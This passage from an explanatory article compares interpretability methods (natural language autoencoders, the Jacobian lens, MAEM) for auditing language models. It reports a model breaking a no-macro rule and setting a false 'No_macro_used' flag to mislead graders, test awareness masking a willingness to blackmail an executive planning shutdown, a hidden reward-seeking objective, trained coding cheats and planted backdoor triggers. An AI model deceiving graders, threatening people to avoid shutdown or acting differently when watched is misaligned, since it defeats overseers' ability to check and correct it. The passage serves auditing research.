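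The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, includes a more worrying case. The task instructions prohibited macros, but the model used one and set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. The NLA's output described the variable as meant to mislead whoever graded the work. Anyone who reads the script can see the false variable, so the NLA adds only the motive, which is the hardest part to verify.

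Auditors also want to know whether a model recognises that it is being tested, because it may behave better during a test it recognises. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each answer and counted the answer as test-aware if the explanation for any of those tokens described the model as recognising a test. By this measure, Opus 4.6 was aware in more than 5% of answers on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never mentioned being tested. The measure also flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions at Anthropic, both of which were conversations about designing evaluations.

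The percentages depend on the number of tokens sampled. If one explanation in a thousand wrongly mentioned a test, sampling 50 tokens per answer would flag 4.9% of answers by mistake. Sampling can also miss real awareness of being tested. In a scenario that gives the model a chance to commit blackmail, the NLA measure was lower than the rate at which the model openly said it was being tested, probably because few of the sampled tokens came from the passages where it said so.

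The measure changed in the right direction when the researchers steered the model towards or away from awareness, and it fell or stayed the same when they made the prompts more realistic. It therefore seems suitable for comparing evaluations, but a score of 20% doesn't mean the model suspects a test 20% of the time.

### A dictionary made from the vocabulary

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a tool from Anthropic that needs neither a trained dictionary nor written explanations. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to say, now or later in the text. For each layer $\ell$, they average the sensitivity of the final layer to that layer's activation over 1,000 prompts:

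$$J_\ell = \mathbb E\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens, described earlier, skips $J_\ell$ and so assumes that directions mean the same thing in a middle layer as in the last one.

The result resembles an SAE's dictionary, with one labeled direction per token. Typically about 25 directions are active above chance. But these directions account for at most 10% of the activations' variance, and they mostly leave out grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the model uses this small part of its activations for deliberate reasoning and for anything it can report. For example, when they told a model to think of a sport and swapped the direction for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the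 model said it had been thinking of rugby.

Researchers applied the lens to the blackmail scenario, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the highest-scoring words included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers then ablated the directions for about 30 words related to tests and fiction.

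| | No ablation | Ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Model says the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

The model's awareness of the test was therefore hiding some willingness to commit blackmail, although it still refused in 93% of the runs with ablation. These runs were compared only with runs without ablation. There was no matched ablation of unrelated words, so general damage to the model could explain part of the change.

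Gurnee and colleagues also examined the model with the hidden objective. At the start of its answers, "reward" and "bias" were often among the 25 highest-scoring words, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?". Neither word appeared in a model without the objective, or when they applied the logit lens to the misaligned model. But the researchers already knew to look for these two words. An auditor without that knowledge would see them in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and might overlook them.

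Another test compared versions of a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. The words "fake", "secretly" and "trick" scored highly when the model began to answer harmless coding requests. Much of this signal appeared after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before any training rewarded it for cheating. The lens may therefore partly show the topics of a model's training documents, so the words aren't proof of intent.

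### What each method gives up

In *Towards Interpreting Any Residual Stream Direction by Scaling Activation Inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) compared several of these tools on Qwen3.6-27B. They had each method describe steering vectors for known concepts or produce related text, then asked a language model to identify the right concept from that output, given ten options. Their method, MAEM, trains a copy of the model to write text that activates a given direction as strongly as possible. Corpus search, the usual way to label SAE latents, finds such text in existing documents.

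| Method | 334 text concepts | 119 behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| MAEM | 95.8% | 83.7% |
| Natural language autoencoder | 92.8% | 85.7% |
| J-lens | 85.3% | 71.4% |
| Corpus search, 10 million tokens | 61.4% | 51.3% |

The differences between MAEM and the NLA were not statistically significant, and both did significantly better than the other two. The low scores for corpus search suggest that some directions seem uninterpretable only because the text searched lacks good examples of them. However, MAEM's examples led to worse automatic descriptions of SAE latents than corpus examples did, so they don't simply replace corpus examples. Picking from ten options is also much easier than an audit, where nobody supplies the options.

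De Schamphelaere and colleagues object that an explanation in words may reflect information from the explaining model rather than from the activation, as in the hidden-objective audit. MAEM's output is easier to verify, because anyone can run the original model on the text and measure whether the direction is active. An SAE latent is also easier to verify, because its value is a simple function of the activation and can't contain invented details, although its label can be wrong.

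| | SAE latents | Natural language autoencoder | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can express | Concepts in the dictionary | Anything the verbalizer can put into words | Concepts that are single tokens |
| Preparation | Train a dictionary and label it | Train two copies of the model | Average over 1,000 prompts |
| Practical on every token | Yes | No | Yes |
| Typical failure | No latent for the problem | Invented details | Relevant computation never becomes a word |

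An auditor could use the J-lens or SAE latents to scan long transcripts, then use the NLA only on the few passages that look suspicious. None of the three is likely to find every problem. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a practised behaviour may become automatic enough to bypass the part of the activation that the J-lens reads. A model with a backdoor may also be unable to describe its trigger.

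De Schamphelaere and colleagues tested MAEM on backdoors they had built, each of which makes the model produce a set of words after a trigger. Given the direction that detects the trigger, MAEM identified the trigger in 69% of samples when it was a topic such as Norway or violins. It never identified triggers that were three-digit numbers, which corpus search identified in 5% of samples.
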